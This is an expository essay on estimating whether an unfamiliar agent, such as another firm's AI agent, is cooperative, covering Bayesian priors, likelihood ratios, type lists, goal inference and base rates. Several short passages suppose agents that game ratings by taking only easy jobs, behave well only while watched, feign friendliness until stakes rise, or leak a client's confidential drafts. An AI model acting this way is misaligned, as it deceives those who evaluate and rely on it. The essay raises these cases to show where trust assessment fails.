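# Estimating whether an unknown agent is cooperative: starting priors, evidence from behaviour, and the uncertainty that remains

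## What the observer is trying to find out, and the basic calculation

Judging whether a stranger will cooperate is an old problem. Philosophers treat it as a question about trust, game theorists as one about incomplete information, and computer scientists as one about modelling other agents. The set-up is much the same in each field. An observer, which may be a person, a program or an institution, meets an agent with which it has little or no history. The observer sees some of what the agent does and must estimate how likely the agent is to cooperate. The resulting number or grade is a rating. A common method is Bayesian, in which the observer starts with a probability and revises it after each act.

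Suppose a law firm's program has four hundred contracts to check by morning and can manage half of them. It could pass the rest to another company's agent, which it has never dealt with. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents from different makers work together, the other agent publishes an "agent card". This short file, kept at a predictable web address, gives the agent's name, a description of what it does, the organisation behind it and the ways to log in. The organisation can sign the card cryptographically. A signature shows where the card came from and that nobody has altered it, but, as *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out, it does not show that the description is true. The program now has very little information beyond whose agent this is and what its owner claims about it.

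The observer may have no record of its own past interactions. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, complain that most language-model systems that plan and act treat every interaction as the first and keep no lasting record of who performed well. In one of their examples, a program buys a plane ticket. A seller with suspiciously low prices may never deliver or may have hidden costs, and a program that doesn't remember this can buy from the same seller again.

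Research on ad hoc teamwork deals with this kind of meeting between strangers. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The field has useful tools, but *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative behaviour by the teammates among the field's key assumptions. The law firm's program can't assume that, because it is trying to find out whether the other agent is cooperative.

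### What a rating can mean

"Cooperative" is ambiguous, so a rating of how cooperative an agent is will be ambiguous too. The word may mean only that the agent often acts cooperatively. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) uses a similar meaning, treating Alice's trust in Bob as her prediction that he will give her a good outcome in future. This meaning is attractive because anyone can count outcomes.

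But people who ask whether an agent is cooperative often want to know why it behaves well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. Philosophers disagree about how much motive matters. On what the entry calls risk-assessment views, a person is trustworthy if they are willing to do what others trust them to do, for whatever reason, and the only question is how likely that willingness is to last. Other theories require a particular motive, such as goodwill. These views differ less than they seem to for an observer who wants a forecast, because a bad motive affects the forecast when it would lead to different conduct in situations the observer has not yet seen. It often would. If the employer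 stopped daydreaming about the women, he would no longer have a reason to treat them well.

A rating might also mean that the observer is better off because the agent is there. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, make this precise with four simulated slot machines. Each machine has two levers and secretly picks one to pay out in each round. One player chooses levers by coin flip for 1,000 rounds, while another pulls one lever 500 times and then the other 500 times. Both use each lever about half the time, so an indifferent machine would pay them about the same. One machine did so, another paid the predictable player more, and two paid that player less. Ortega and Legg call a machine friendly if it shifts payoffs in the player's favour, compared with an indifferent baseline, and adversarial if it shifts them the other way. A single parameter sets the direction and strength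 of the shift. It is 0 for the indifferent machine, 1 for the friendly one, and −1 and −2 for the two adversarial ones. Applying this definition requires knowing the baseline, and the law firm's program will rarely know what would have happened had the other agent been indifferent.

An agent can be cooperative in one of the three senses but not in the others. The contract-checking agent might accept every job because its owner wants copies of the documents. Its rate of cooperative acts would then be perfect, but its disposition would be bad and the law firm would be worse off for having met it. Bayesian methods use the acts to infer the disposition. The observer considers the effect on itself afterwards, when it decides what to hand over.

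### Unwilling, unable, and untrusted

An agent that fails to help may not want to, or may not know how. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) illustrates this with two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. If they split up, the car on the motorway gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. If both take the motorway, they get 3 each. A bystander would see the same congestion whether the cars couldn't plan and communicate well enough to split up or each wanted the motorway to itself. The paper therefore measures alignment (how similar the parties' preferences are) separately from capability (how well an agent achieves its aims, whatever they are), and requires measures that allow any combination of the two.

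Agents often enough fail to cooperate simply because they are unable to, so an observer has to allow for it. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes. Each model first solved a maze alone. Then two copies of the model each received a map with about half the squares blanked out, and had to agree on every move. Virtually all the models did reliably worse together than alone, although neither copy had anything to gain by holding back. In one failed run, one copy gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row. The start and the goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings agree, so the mistake was not immediately clear. An observer who scored that run as a refusal to cooperate would have been wrong. However, this was a toy task, and newer models may do better.

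The remedies also differ, which gives the observer a way to tell the cases apart. Davidson and colleagues found that much of the gap closed when a stronger model led the opening turns before handing over to a weaker one. Such help should do little for an agent that does not want to cooperate. For this reason, *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) separates the belief that the other agent is capable of producing the result from the belief that it is willing to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also calls for audits of agent markets to separate failures of execution from malicious instructions, so that liability falls on the right party.

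The observer can also be incompetent. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that an agent that understands its environment poorly may mistake another agent's cooperation for defection, or defection for cooperation.

Trust, which is an attitude of the observer, should be kept separate from trustworthiness, which is a property of the agent. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophy and psychology agree on this distinction and that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that trust works as a private threshold, so an agent with an excellent public record may still fall short of what a particular client requires for a high-stakes job. A rating summarises the observer's evidence and assumptions, so two careful observers can rate the same agent differently.

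### Types, priors and the odds rule

The calculation needs hypotheses that predict what the agent will do. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call such a hypothesis a type, a term that goes back to John Harsanyi's work on games in the 1960s. They treat a type as a "blackbox programme" that takes in the history of the interaction and outputs a probability for each action the agent could take next. There are infinitely many possible types, so the observer guesses a small number of them and checks which one best predicts the agent's behaviour.

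Two simple types of agent are enough to show the method. A cooperative agent cooperates 90% of the time and an uncooperative agent 50% of the time, regardless of what has happened before. The uncooperative agent is hard to spot because it often cooperates too.

The prior is the probability the observer gives to each type before it has seen the agent do anything. The posterior is the probability after the observed conduct has had its effect. Between them stands the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the agent is cooperative than if it is not. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. With $C$ for cooperative, $U$ for uncooperative and $E$ for what the observer saw,

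$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(U \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid U)}$$

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a cooperative act and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a refusal. Because each type's rate stays the same from one act to the next, the observer can multiply the odds by the matching ratio after each act. The following example compares two observers who watch the same five cooperative acts, one starting from a prior of 0.5 and the other from 0.1.

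| Cooperative acts seen | Odds (prior 0.5) | Posterior | Odds (prior 0.1) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 10.50 | 0.91 | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 18.90 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 0.68 |

Both observers multiplied their odds by 18.9, so they agree about the strength of the evidence. They end up at 0.95 and 0.68 because they started with different priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) entry counts it as a virtue of the rule that, where people agree on how well each hypothesis predicts the data, any remaining dispute comes down to their priors. Someone therefore has to defend the choice of prior.

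One refusal cancels out nearly three cooperative acts, because the cooperative type hardly ever refuses, while the uncooperative type cooperates half the time. If the sixth act is a refusal, the first observer's estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.79 and the second's from 0.68 to 0.30.

The weak point of this calculation is the choice of 0.9 and 0.5 as the probabilities of cooperating. If uncooperative agents actually cooperate 80% of the time, each cooperative act multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and five of them raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.64 instead of 0.95. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* applies the same rule to a scale of cooperativeness from 0 to 1 instead of two types, and says that estimating these action probabilities is very difficult in general. In symmetric settings with no hidden information, it suggests that the observer can estimate how probable an action would be by asking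 how likely it would be to take that action itself if it had a given level of cooperativeness. The law firm's program can't use this shortcut because it doesn't see what the other agent sees.

### Measuring the evidence in bits

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. In an example from the LessWrong page *odds technical explanation*, a probability rises from 1/3 to 4/5, which takes the odds from 1:2 to 4:1. The base-2 logarithm of the odds rises from −1 to +2, so the evidence amounts to 3 bits. In the running example, a cooperative act provides about 0.85 bits of evidence in the agent's favour, and a refusal provides about 2.32 bits against it.

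Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For each possibility, take the logarithm of one over its probability, which is large for surprising outcomes and small for expected ones, and average the results, weighting each by its probability:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If the observer gives each of the two types a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. After the five cooperative acts, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits.

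Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log likelihood ratio per observation in favour of the true hypothesis, so it measures how fast evidence accumulates. If the agent is cooperative, nine acts in ten add 0.85 bits in its favour and one in ten subtracts 2.32 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits per act. An observer who starts at even odds therefore needs about eight acts, on average, to collect the 4.3 bits that make odds of 20 to 1. Five cooperative acts in a row provide almost as much evidence because none of them is a refusal.

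### Two assumptions

The calculation assumes that the agent's true type is on the observer's list. Albrecht and colleagues stress that it may not be, and the calculation doesn't show when it isn't. For example, an agent might cooperate 70% of the time, which matches neither type. After 70 cooperative acts and 30 refusals, the odds would be about 1,260 to 1 that it is the type that cooperates half the time, and the observer would be almost certain of something false. The rule only divides probability among the listed types, so detecting that they all fit badly requires a separate check. Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test, run during the interaction, of whether a hypothesised type could plausibly have produced the agent's behaviour.

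The calculation also assumes that the agent acts the same whether or not anyone is watching. Wang and colleagues explicitly make a broader assumption, that an agent's trustworthiness does not depend on the rewards or sanctions it might receive and that it treats all partners alike. This may be fair for a shop that doesn't pick favourites among its customers, but it is less safe for an agent that knows it is being rated. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes one easy way for an agent to exploit a rating system, by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs until its record looks good. In the running example, if an uncooperative agent also cooperates 90% of the time while it is watched, the likelihood ratio of a cooperative act is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the observer who started at 0.1 is still at 0.1 after five such acts.

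## Saying in advance what cooperative conduct would look like

The running example used assumed cooperation rates of 0.9 and 0.5 for its two types. Someone has to supply these rates, because an observer can't use an act as evidence without knowing how probable it would be under each type.

An observer has to estimate how likely cooperative and uncooperative agents are to behave in a given way before the agent acts. Suppose a contract-checking agent sends one contract back unread. A cooperative agent might do that because the contract contains a client's medical records, and an uncooperative one because the contract is long. An observer who chooses between these explanations afterwards can make the refusal support whatever it already believed. If it had written down beforehand that a cooperative agent refuses such contracts 60% of the time and an uncooperative one 50%, the refusal would multiply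 the odds that the agent is cooperative by 1.2.

An observer can get these probabilities by writing out complete policies, by guessing at goals and working out what each would lead an agent to do, or by measuring how the agent responds to the observer's own choices.

### A list of candidate policies

Albrecht and colleagues study an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which works from a list of policies, the types introduced earlier. These can describe agents that the running example leaves out, such as a reciprocating agent that cooperates 90% of the time after the observer has cooperated but 10% of the time after the observer has refused. Experts can write the policies by hand, a program can generate them from the rules of the interaction, or machine learning can extract them from old records.

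Write $H^t$ for the history up to time $t$, $a^\tau$ for what the agent did at time $\tau$, and $\pi(H^\tau, a^\tau, \theta)$ for the probability that an agent of type $\theta$ would do that after history $H^\tau$. HBA's posterior is then

$$P(\theta \mid H^t) = \frac{L(H^t \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L(H^t \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}, \qquad L(H^t \mid \theta) = \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(H^\tau, a^\tau, \theta)$$

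With two types whose rates never change, this is the odds rule again.

HBA uses the posterior to choose its own actions. It calculates the expected payoff of each available action against each type, weights these payoffs by the posterior, and picks the action with the highest total. The calculation covers several future moves and includes how the agent's replies would change the posterior, so HBA may choose an action partly for what it would reveal. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of future moves covered.

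Albrecht and colleagues prove that HBA's predictions of the agent's future actions converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps the same type throughout, the list includes that type, and every type on the list has a prior above zero. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. In their simulated games, with ten types on the list, HBA usually found the true one in under 20 rounds.

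An observer can predict an agent correctly and still not know its type. Albrecht and colleagues describe two unforgiving types, both of which cooperate as long as the observer does. When the observer refuses, the first type retaliates with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5. After retaliating, either type refuses forever. If the agent retaliates at the first refusal, an observer who started at even odds now gives the second type a probability of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. That probability will stay the same, because both types behave identically from then on. The remaining uncertainty doesn't affect predictions of the agent's next move in this interaction, but it matters for predicting how the agent would treat a new partner who refused once.

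The guarantee also fails if the agent changes type. An agent that picked one of the running example's two types at random before each act would cooperate 70% of the time. As the earlier calculation for a 70% cooperator showed, the observer would end up almost certain that this agent was the uncooperative type. Albrecht and colleagues consider a different formula for such cases, which adds the probabilities of the agent's acts instead of multiplying them. It gives the right mixture of types if, in the long run, different types never choose the same action and none acts at random.

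The types in the running example break both conditions, and the adding formula works badly for them. If the agent is cooperative, the cooperative type gives the agent's acts an average probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the uncooperative type gives them 0.5. An observer that started at 0.5 would settle at 0.82/1.32, or about 0.62, however long it watched. If the agent were uncooperative, the observer would stay at 0.5.

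HBA also has to observe everything relevant. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) assumes that the observer always knows the full history of states and actions before it decides. The law firm's program can observe the contracts that come back, but not whether the other agent kept copies.

### When the true type is missing

A list without the true type may do no harm, or it may make success impossible. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that alternates left and right, starting with left, and an observer that uses HBA and must match the agent's choice once. They first give HBA two wrong types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so HBA completes the task. They then give it a single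 type that alternates starting with right. HBA now chooses wrongly in every round, yet always predicts that it will succeed in the next.

One safeguard is to include a model that learns the agent's behaviour from scratch. In this example, any standard learning method would pick up the alternation, and the posterior would shift towards the learned model. Another safeguard is to test the listed types themselves.

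Albrecht and colleagues propose a test in which the observer uses the hypothesised type to generate an imaginary action at each step, in the same situation the real agent faced. The observer scores the real and imaginary sequences for how well they fit the type and takes the difference. It generates further imaginary sequences, 50 in most of their experiments, to learn how large such differences get by chance. If the real agent's difference would be very unlikely under the type, the observer rejects the type. It can then try new hypotheses or fall back on a cautious policy, such as the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The same test works on the whole weighted list of types, because a weighted mixture of types is itself a type.

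One of their scores divides the probability of the action the agent took by the probability of the type's most likely action. This is useless for testing the running example's uncooperative type, which cooperates and refuses equally often, so every act scores 1. Another score compares how often each action occurred with how often the type predicts it, and this one would show that neither type fits an agent that cooperates 70% of the time. A type that cooperates half the time would produce 70 or more cooperative acts in 100 only about 4 times in 100,000, and one that cooperates 90% of the time would produce 70 or fewer even more rarely.

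But counting how often an agent takes each action can also fail. Albrecht and colleagues tested it on agents whose action probabilities changed at random from step to step. Over time, every such agent used each action about equally often, so counts alone were barely useful for distinguishing a wrong hypothesis from a right one. Most combinations of scores did far better, and the test's accuracy was often close to 100% over 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each.

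Accuracy was less consistent with agents that adapted to their partner. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it often failed to reject wrong ones because the observer's actions had never prompted the behaviour that would have shown they were wrong. Accuracy improved when the observer acted at random, especially for agents built as decision trees, but remained fairly low for agents built as neural networks. The reciprocating agent described above shows why the observer's actions matter. If the observer always cooperates, this agent cooperates 90% of the time, just like the running example's cooperative type. No record, however long, can distinguish the two unless the observer refuses at least once.

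### Working back from actions to goals

Writing out policies is laborious because each has to cover every situation. A goal is shorter to state and predicts what the agent will do in situations nobody has seen. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for inferring goals, since learning a separate rule for each situation takes many observations. To infer a goal, the observer assumes that the agent chooses roughly what is best for its goal, calculates the probability of the observed action under each candidate goal, and applies Bayes' rule.

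For cooperation, the relevant part of the goal is how much weight the agent gives to other people's payoffs. Psychologists call this its social value orientation. Terada and colleagues express it as an angle $\theta$:

$$\text{utility} = \cos\theta \times \text{own payoff} + \sin\theta \times \text{other's payoff}$$

At 0° the agent cares only about itself, and at 45° it weights both payoffs equally. The two self-driving cars from the earlier example show how an act can reveal the angle. Suppose one car knows that the other will take the motorway. If it takes the motorway too, each gets 3. If it gives way by taking the beachfront road, it gets 2 and the other gets 6. Giving way is the better choice only if 2 cos θ + 6 sin θ exceeds 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ, which requires tan θ to be above 1/3, or θ to be above about 18°. A car that gives way, if it chose sensibly, therefore values a point for the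 other car at more than a third of a point for itself. Since real agents make mistakes, the models treat better choices as more probable rather than certain.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applies this reasoning to scenes in which one agent helps or hinders another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. Its model assumes that the agent acts approximately rationally, given its surroundings and its own model of the other agents. The paper reports that this model fits people's judgements better than a simpler one based on perceptual cues. Cues such as direction of movement can mislead, because an agent escaping from a corner may have to run straight towards its pursuer. *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) argues from experiments with 10-month-olds that even infants judge helpers by the mental states behind their actions.

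Terada and colleagues compared their model with the judgements of 711 people, using data from an earlier experiment. Each person played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The counterpart followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy and showed a facial expression after each round. A cooperative set of expressions included joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, and a competitive set swapped them. The model's inferred angle correlated at 0.36 with participants' final ratings of the counterpart's reputation. Its predicted chance of cooperation correlated at 0.42 with what participants expected in the last round, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their answers.

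The experiment shows something about how people form such judgements, but not whether the judgements are right, because the counterparts followed preset strategies and had no real orientation to discover. Terada and colleagues also note that they derived the probabilities of choices and expressions from theory and did not check them against data. The model's estimate of an extortionate counterpart's orientation was more prosocial when the counterpart displayed the cooperative set of expressions. An observer who reasons the same way can be too generous to an agent that can show regret without giving anything up.

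### When one act fits several goals

A helpful act can come from concern for the partner or from calculated self-interest. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) studies this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a valuable stag together or each catch a less valuable rabbit alone. It ranks players by how many levels deep they reason. A first-level player ignores the other's goals, a second-level player assumes the other is at the first level, and so on. In the simulations, low-level players went for the rabbit and high-level players went for the stag. An observer who knew the possible levels could identify a simulated player's level after about 60 moves.

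Yoshida and colleagues show that a player that doesn't reason about its partner can behave exactly like one that does, if its payoffs include a concern for the partner. More rounds of the same game would not tell the two apart. The observer would need a different situation, such as one in which helping the partner leaves the helper worse off. A player that hunted the stag only for its own share should then stop helping.

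An observer may not even know whether the other party has goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. It is either a device, which reacts by a fixed rule to its last move and the square in front of it, or an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. Both explanations allow for occasional mistakes, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds for "device" rose above 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds for "agent" were about 940 to 1. Software that accepts every job raises a similar question. If it is only following a fixed rule, the observer should ask when the rule applies and needn't look for a motive.

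On another route, the triangle changed its target partway. For much of the walk, its moves were evidence against the magenta balloon but didn't show which of the others it was heading for. The target became clear only when the triangle entered a particular corridor. An observer who had to name the target before then would have been guessing, even with a perfect model of every goal.

The same route shows that a list of goals can also be incomplete, and that leaving out a hypothesis can produce very large odds. If the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, the odds favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to 1. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, and the same moves by the triangle favoured the agent explanation by an even larger factor.

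### Watching how the other side reacts

The slot machines that Ortega and Legg simulated show what an observer can learn from the other side's reactions. Let $X$ be the lever that the player chooses and $Z$ the lever that will pay. Each side has a baseline strategy $Q$, which it would use if it knew nothing about the other, and an actual strategy $P$. One quantity links the two sides:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[U(X,Z)] - \frac{1}{\alpha} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big) - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)$$

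The first term is the player's expected payoff. The other two are penalties on each side for moving away from its baseline, measured as relative entropy with natural logarithms. The player tries to maximize $J$, and $\alpha$ sets how freely it can change its strategy.

The parameter $\beta$ is the same one that distinguished friendly from adversarial machines earlier. If it is positive, the machine also makes $J$ as large as it can, so it moves the reward towards the levers that the player tends to pull. If $\beta$ is negative, the machine makes $J$ as small as it can. The last term then adds to $J$, so moving away from the baseline is still penalised. The penalty shrinks as $\beta$ gets further from 0 in either direction, so the machine stays close to its baseline when $\beta$ is near 0 and moves further from it when $\beta$ is large and positive or large and negative.

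The best strategy for the machine is

$$P(z) = \frac{Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)}}{\sum_{z'} Q(z')\,e^{\beta U(z')}}$$

where $U(z)$ is the payoff the player can expect if the reward is behind lever $z$. In the experiment, the machines' baseline was to put the reward behind the first lever with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. A player who flips a coin has the same chance of finding the reward wherever it is, so $U(z)$ is 0.5 for both levers. The factor $e^{\beta U(z)}$ is then the same for both and cancels. The machine stays at its baseline, and the player wins 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 per round whatever $\beta$ is.

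If the player is certain to pull the first lever, $U$ is 1 for that lever and 0 for the other. At $\beta = 1$, the machine puts the reward there with probability $0.4e/(0.4e + 0.6)$, or 0.64, and the same calculation for the second lever gives 0.80. A player who pulls each lever for half the rounds wins 0.72 per round on average. The formula gives these expected winnings per round for the four machines that Ortega and Legg simulated:

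| Machine | Coin flips | Always first lever | Always second lever | Half the rounds on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (β = 1) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Indifferent (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial (β = −1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial (β = −2) | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The coin-flipping player can't tell the machines apart because it gives them no opportunity to help or harm it. Predictable play gives them that opportunity, but against the machine at −1 the player earns 0.22 of a payout less per round than it would by flipping coins.

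This loss can be worth accepting. Suppose the player knows the baseline and only has to decide between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = -1$. Each predictable round provides about 0.65 bits of evidence on average, so about seven rounds would turn even odds into odds of 20 to 1. If the machine is a foe, the player gives up about one and a half payouts over those seven rounds. A player with a thousand rounds ahead should accept that, but a law firm should not if its first trial contract is also its most sensitive one.

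A player who never learns whether the machine is friendly can also lose out, even when it is. Ortega and Legg tested a game with four levers, in which the lever with the highest average payoff also had the least variable payoff. That lever was the best choice when the machine was indifferent. As the machine became friendlier, the best choice moved to levers with more variable payoffs, because the machine could shift those payoffs more easily in the player's favour.

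Flipping coins is useful here because it reveals the baseline. The machine doesn't react to coin flips, and exactly one lever holds the reward in each round, so the player can count how often the reward was behind each lever. It can then play predictably and see whether the machine departs from those frequencies. This only works if the baseline stays constant. Suppose an indifferent machine favours the first lever for 500 rounds and the second for the next 500, for reasons unrelated to the player. A player who happened to pull them in that order would wrongly conclude that the machine was friendly. Ortega and Legg acknowledge that learning $\beta$ over repeated rounds needs an extra assumption of this kind. Mixing coin flips and predictable pulls throughout the game would help, since a drifting baseline would show up in both.

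The method replaces a short list of types with a continuous scale, but the scale can still leave out the true type. It cannot represent an agent that helps on small matters and cheats on large ones, or one that pretends to be friendly until the stakes rise.

### Friendly to whom

In Ortega and Legg's definition, $U$ is one player's payoff, so the same machine can be a friend to one player and a foe to another without any change in its behaviour. If a second player wins whenever the first loses, the second player's payoff is 1 minus the first's, and putting this into the formula turns $\beta = 1$ into $\beta = -1$. The machine that gives the first player 0.72 per round gives the second 0.28.

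The contract-checking agent could be in the same position. It might help the law firm by showing it drafts that another client had sent in confidence. Judged by the firm's payoffs, this is very friendly, but the other client would rate the agent very low. Goal inference also misses this harm if the only "other" in the utility formula is the observer, as does a list of policies if "cooperative" means only that the agent does what the observer asks. An observer who wants to know how the agent treats people in general must include other people's payoffs in the definition before starting to watch, and needs some way to see what happens to those people.

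## Choosing a starting probability when there is no record

The observer has to give each type on its list a probability before it sees the agent act. In the running example, this choice determined whether five cooperative acts in a row led to a probability of 0.95 or 0.68. The observer can use a rule designed to express ignorance, or it can look at how similar agents have behaved. It may also start low to discourage bad agents from coming back under new names.

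### Priors that express ignorance

Instead of asking which of the two types the agent is, the observer can estimate its rate of cooperation, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The uniform prior treats every rate as equally likely. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary cooperative act and one imaginary refusal to the record. If the agent cooperates ten times out of ten, the estimate is therefore 11/12, or 0.917.

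Other priors use fewer imaginary acts. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one that adds half an act of each kind, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed one that adds none. They give these estimates of the agent's rate (the mean of the posterior):

| Cooperative acts | Uniform | Jeffreys | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None seen yet | 0.500 | 0.500 | undefined |
| 1 out of 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
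| 9 out of 10 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.900 |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.917 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 100 out of 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

A uniform prior treats all rates of cooperation as equally likely because an ignorant observer has no reason to favour one over another. However, the result depends on the scale used. An observer who cares whether the agent will cooperate twice in a row could instead put a uniform prior on the chance of that happening, which is the square of the rate. The probability that the rate is below 0.5 would then be 0.25 rather than 0.5. Jeffreys designed a method that gives the same answer on either scale, but the resulting prior puts extra weight on rates near 0 and 1, which is itself an assumption about agents.

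Haldane's prior puts even more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. It suits a population in which almost every agent either always cooperates or never does, so that one act nearly always shows which type an agent is. It is a poor choice for judging a stranger, because a single cooperative act raises the estimated probability of cooperation to 1.0, which treats a later refusal as impossible. Strictly speaking, it doesn't even produce a valid probability distribution until the observer has seen at least one cooperative act and one refusal.

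If the observer gives equal probability to each type on a list, the starting probability still depends on how the possibilities are divided. In the running example, giving the two types 0.5 each implies a probability of 0.7 that the agent's first act will be cooperative, while the uniform prior on rates implies 0.5. If the observer then splits the uncooperative type into a lazy one and a greedy one and shares the probability equally again, the cooperative type's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the observer has learned nothing new about the agent.

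Şensoy, Yilmaz and Norman (2016), in *Stage*, report that trust systems usually assume all agents are equally trustworthy when there is no evidence about them, and they call this assumption naive. An observer almost always knows something about a stranger, such as who made it or what kind of work it does.

### Base rates and reference classes

The share of cooperative agents in a group is the group's base rate. When the group resembles the new agent, the base rate is a better starting point than an ignorance prior because it comes from real conduct. If 28 of the 40 outside agents the law firm has used turned out to be cooperative, the firm could start with a probability of 0.7 that the next one is cooperative. Five cooperative acts would then raise that probability to 0.98.

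A new agent's starting probability depends on which group of earlier agents it is compared with, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing that group the reference-class problem. Suppose the new agent's maker is less than a year old and specialises in legal work. Of the firm's 40 agents, 10 came from makers that young, and 4 of those were cooperative. Another 12 came from legal specialists, and 11 of those were cooperative. The new agent could therefore start at 0.4 based on its maker's age, 0.92 based on its maker's specialty, or 0.7 based on all 40 agents.

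Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here the narrowest class is young makers that specialise in legal work, and the firm may have met only one. Estimates from the larger groups are also unreliable. If 70% of all agents were cooperative and the maker's age made no difference, a sample of ten would contain four or fewer cooperative agents about one time in 20. An observer who checks enough groups will find some that look unusual by chance.

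The firm's 40 agents are also not a random sample, because the firm chose them. Player (2019), in *Trust assessment in the context of unrepresentative information*, argues that trust and stereotype models make this worse by encouraging an agent to keep returning to the same partners, so that it learns more about them but becomes less certain about everyone else. Player proposes that agents detect when their experience lacks diversity and then assess strangers differently. In simulations, her methods led agents to choose better partners, and they helped most when data were sparse.

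### Learning which features matter

An observer can learn from past partners which features go with good conduct, instead of picking a reference class by hand. Researchers in multi-agent systems call these learned associations stereotypes. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013), each agent learns stereotypes from the features and behaviour of its own partners, then applies them to strangers. Agents can also share their stereotypes. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) describes an earlier system of this kind that used a learning algorithm called M5, which builds a tree that splits past partners by their features and fits a formula to each branch.

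The uniform prior is equivalent to two imaginary acts, one cooperative and one a refusal. A stereotype can replace that even split. If the agent's features predict a cooperation rate of 0.8, the two acts become 1.6 cooperative acts and 0.4 of a refusal. After ten cooperative acts out of ten, the estimate is 11.6/12, or 0.967. With a predicted rate of 0.2, the same ten acts give 0.867. The gap between the two estimates has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.1.

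Liu and colleagues' StereoTrust model sorts past partners into overlapping groups and combines the records of every group a stranger belongs to. They tested it on Epinions, a website where users reviewed products and rated each other's reviews. Their data covered 5,215 users and about 5 million ratings, from which they drew 20 observers and 150 reviewers to judge. The groups were product categories, and each observer used the three that best separated good reviewers from bad ones. They took each reviewer's true value to be the average rating of their reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1.

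StereoTrust's estimates were off by 0.10 on average when it used stereotypes alone. Pooling the opinions of other users whom the observer considered honest gave an error of 0.13. When Liu and colleagues combined stereotypes with other users' opinions, the error was 0.05 with one formula for combining groups and 0.11 with the other.

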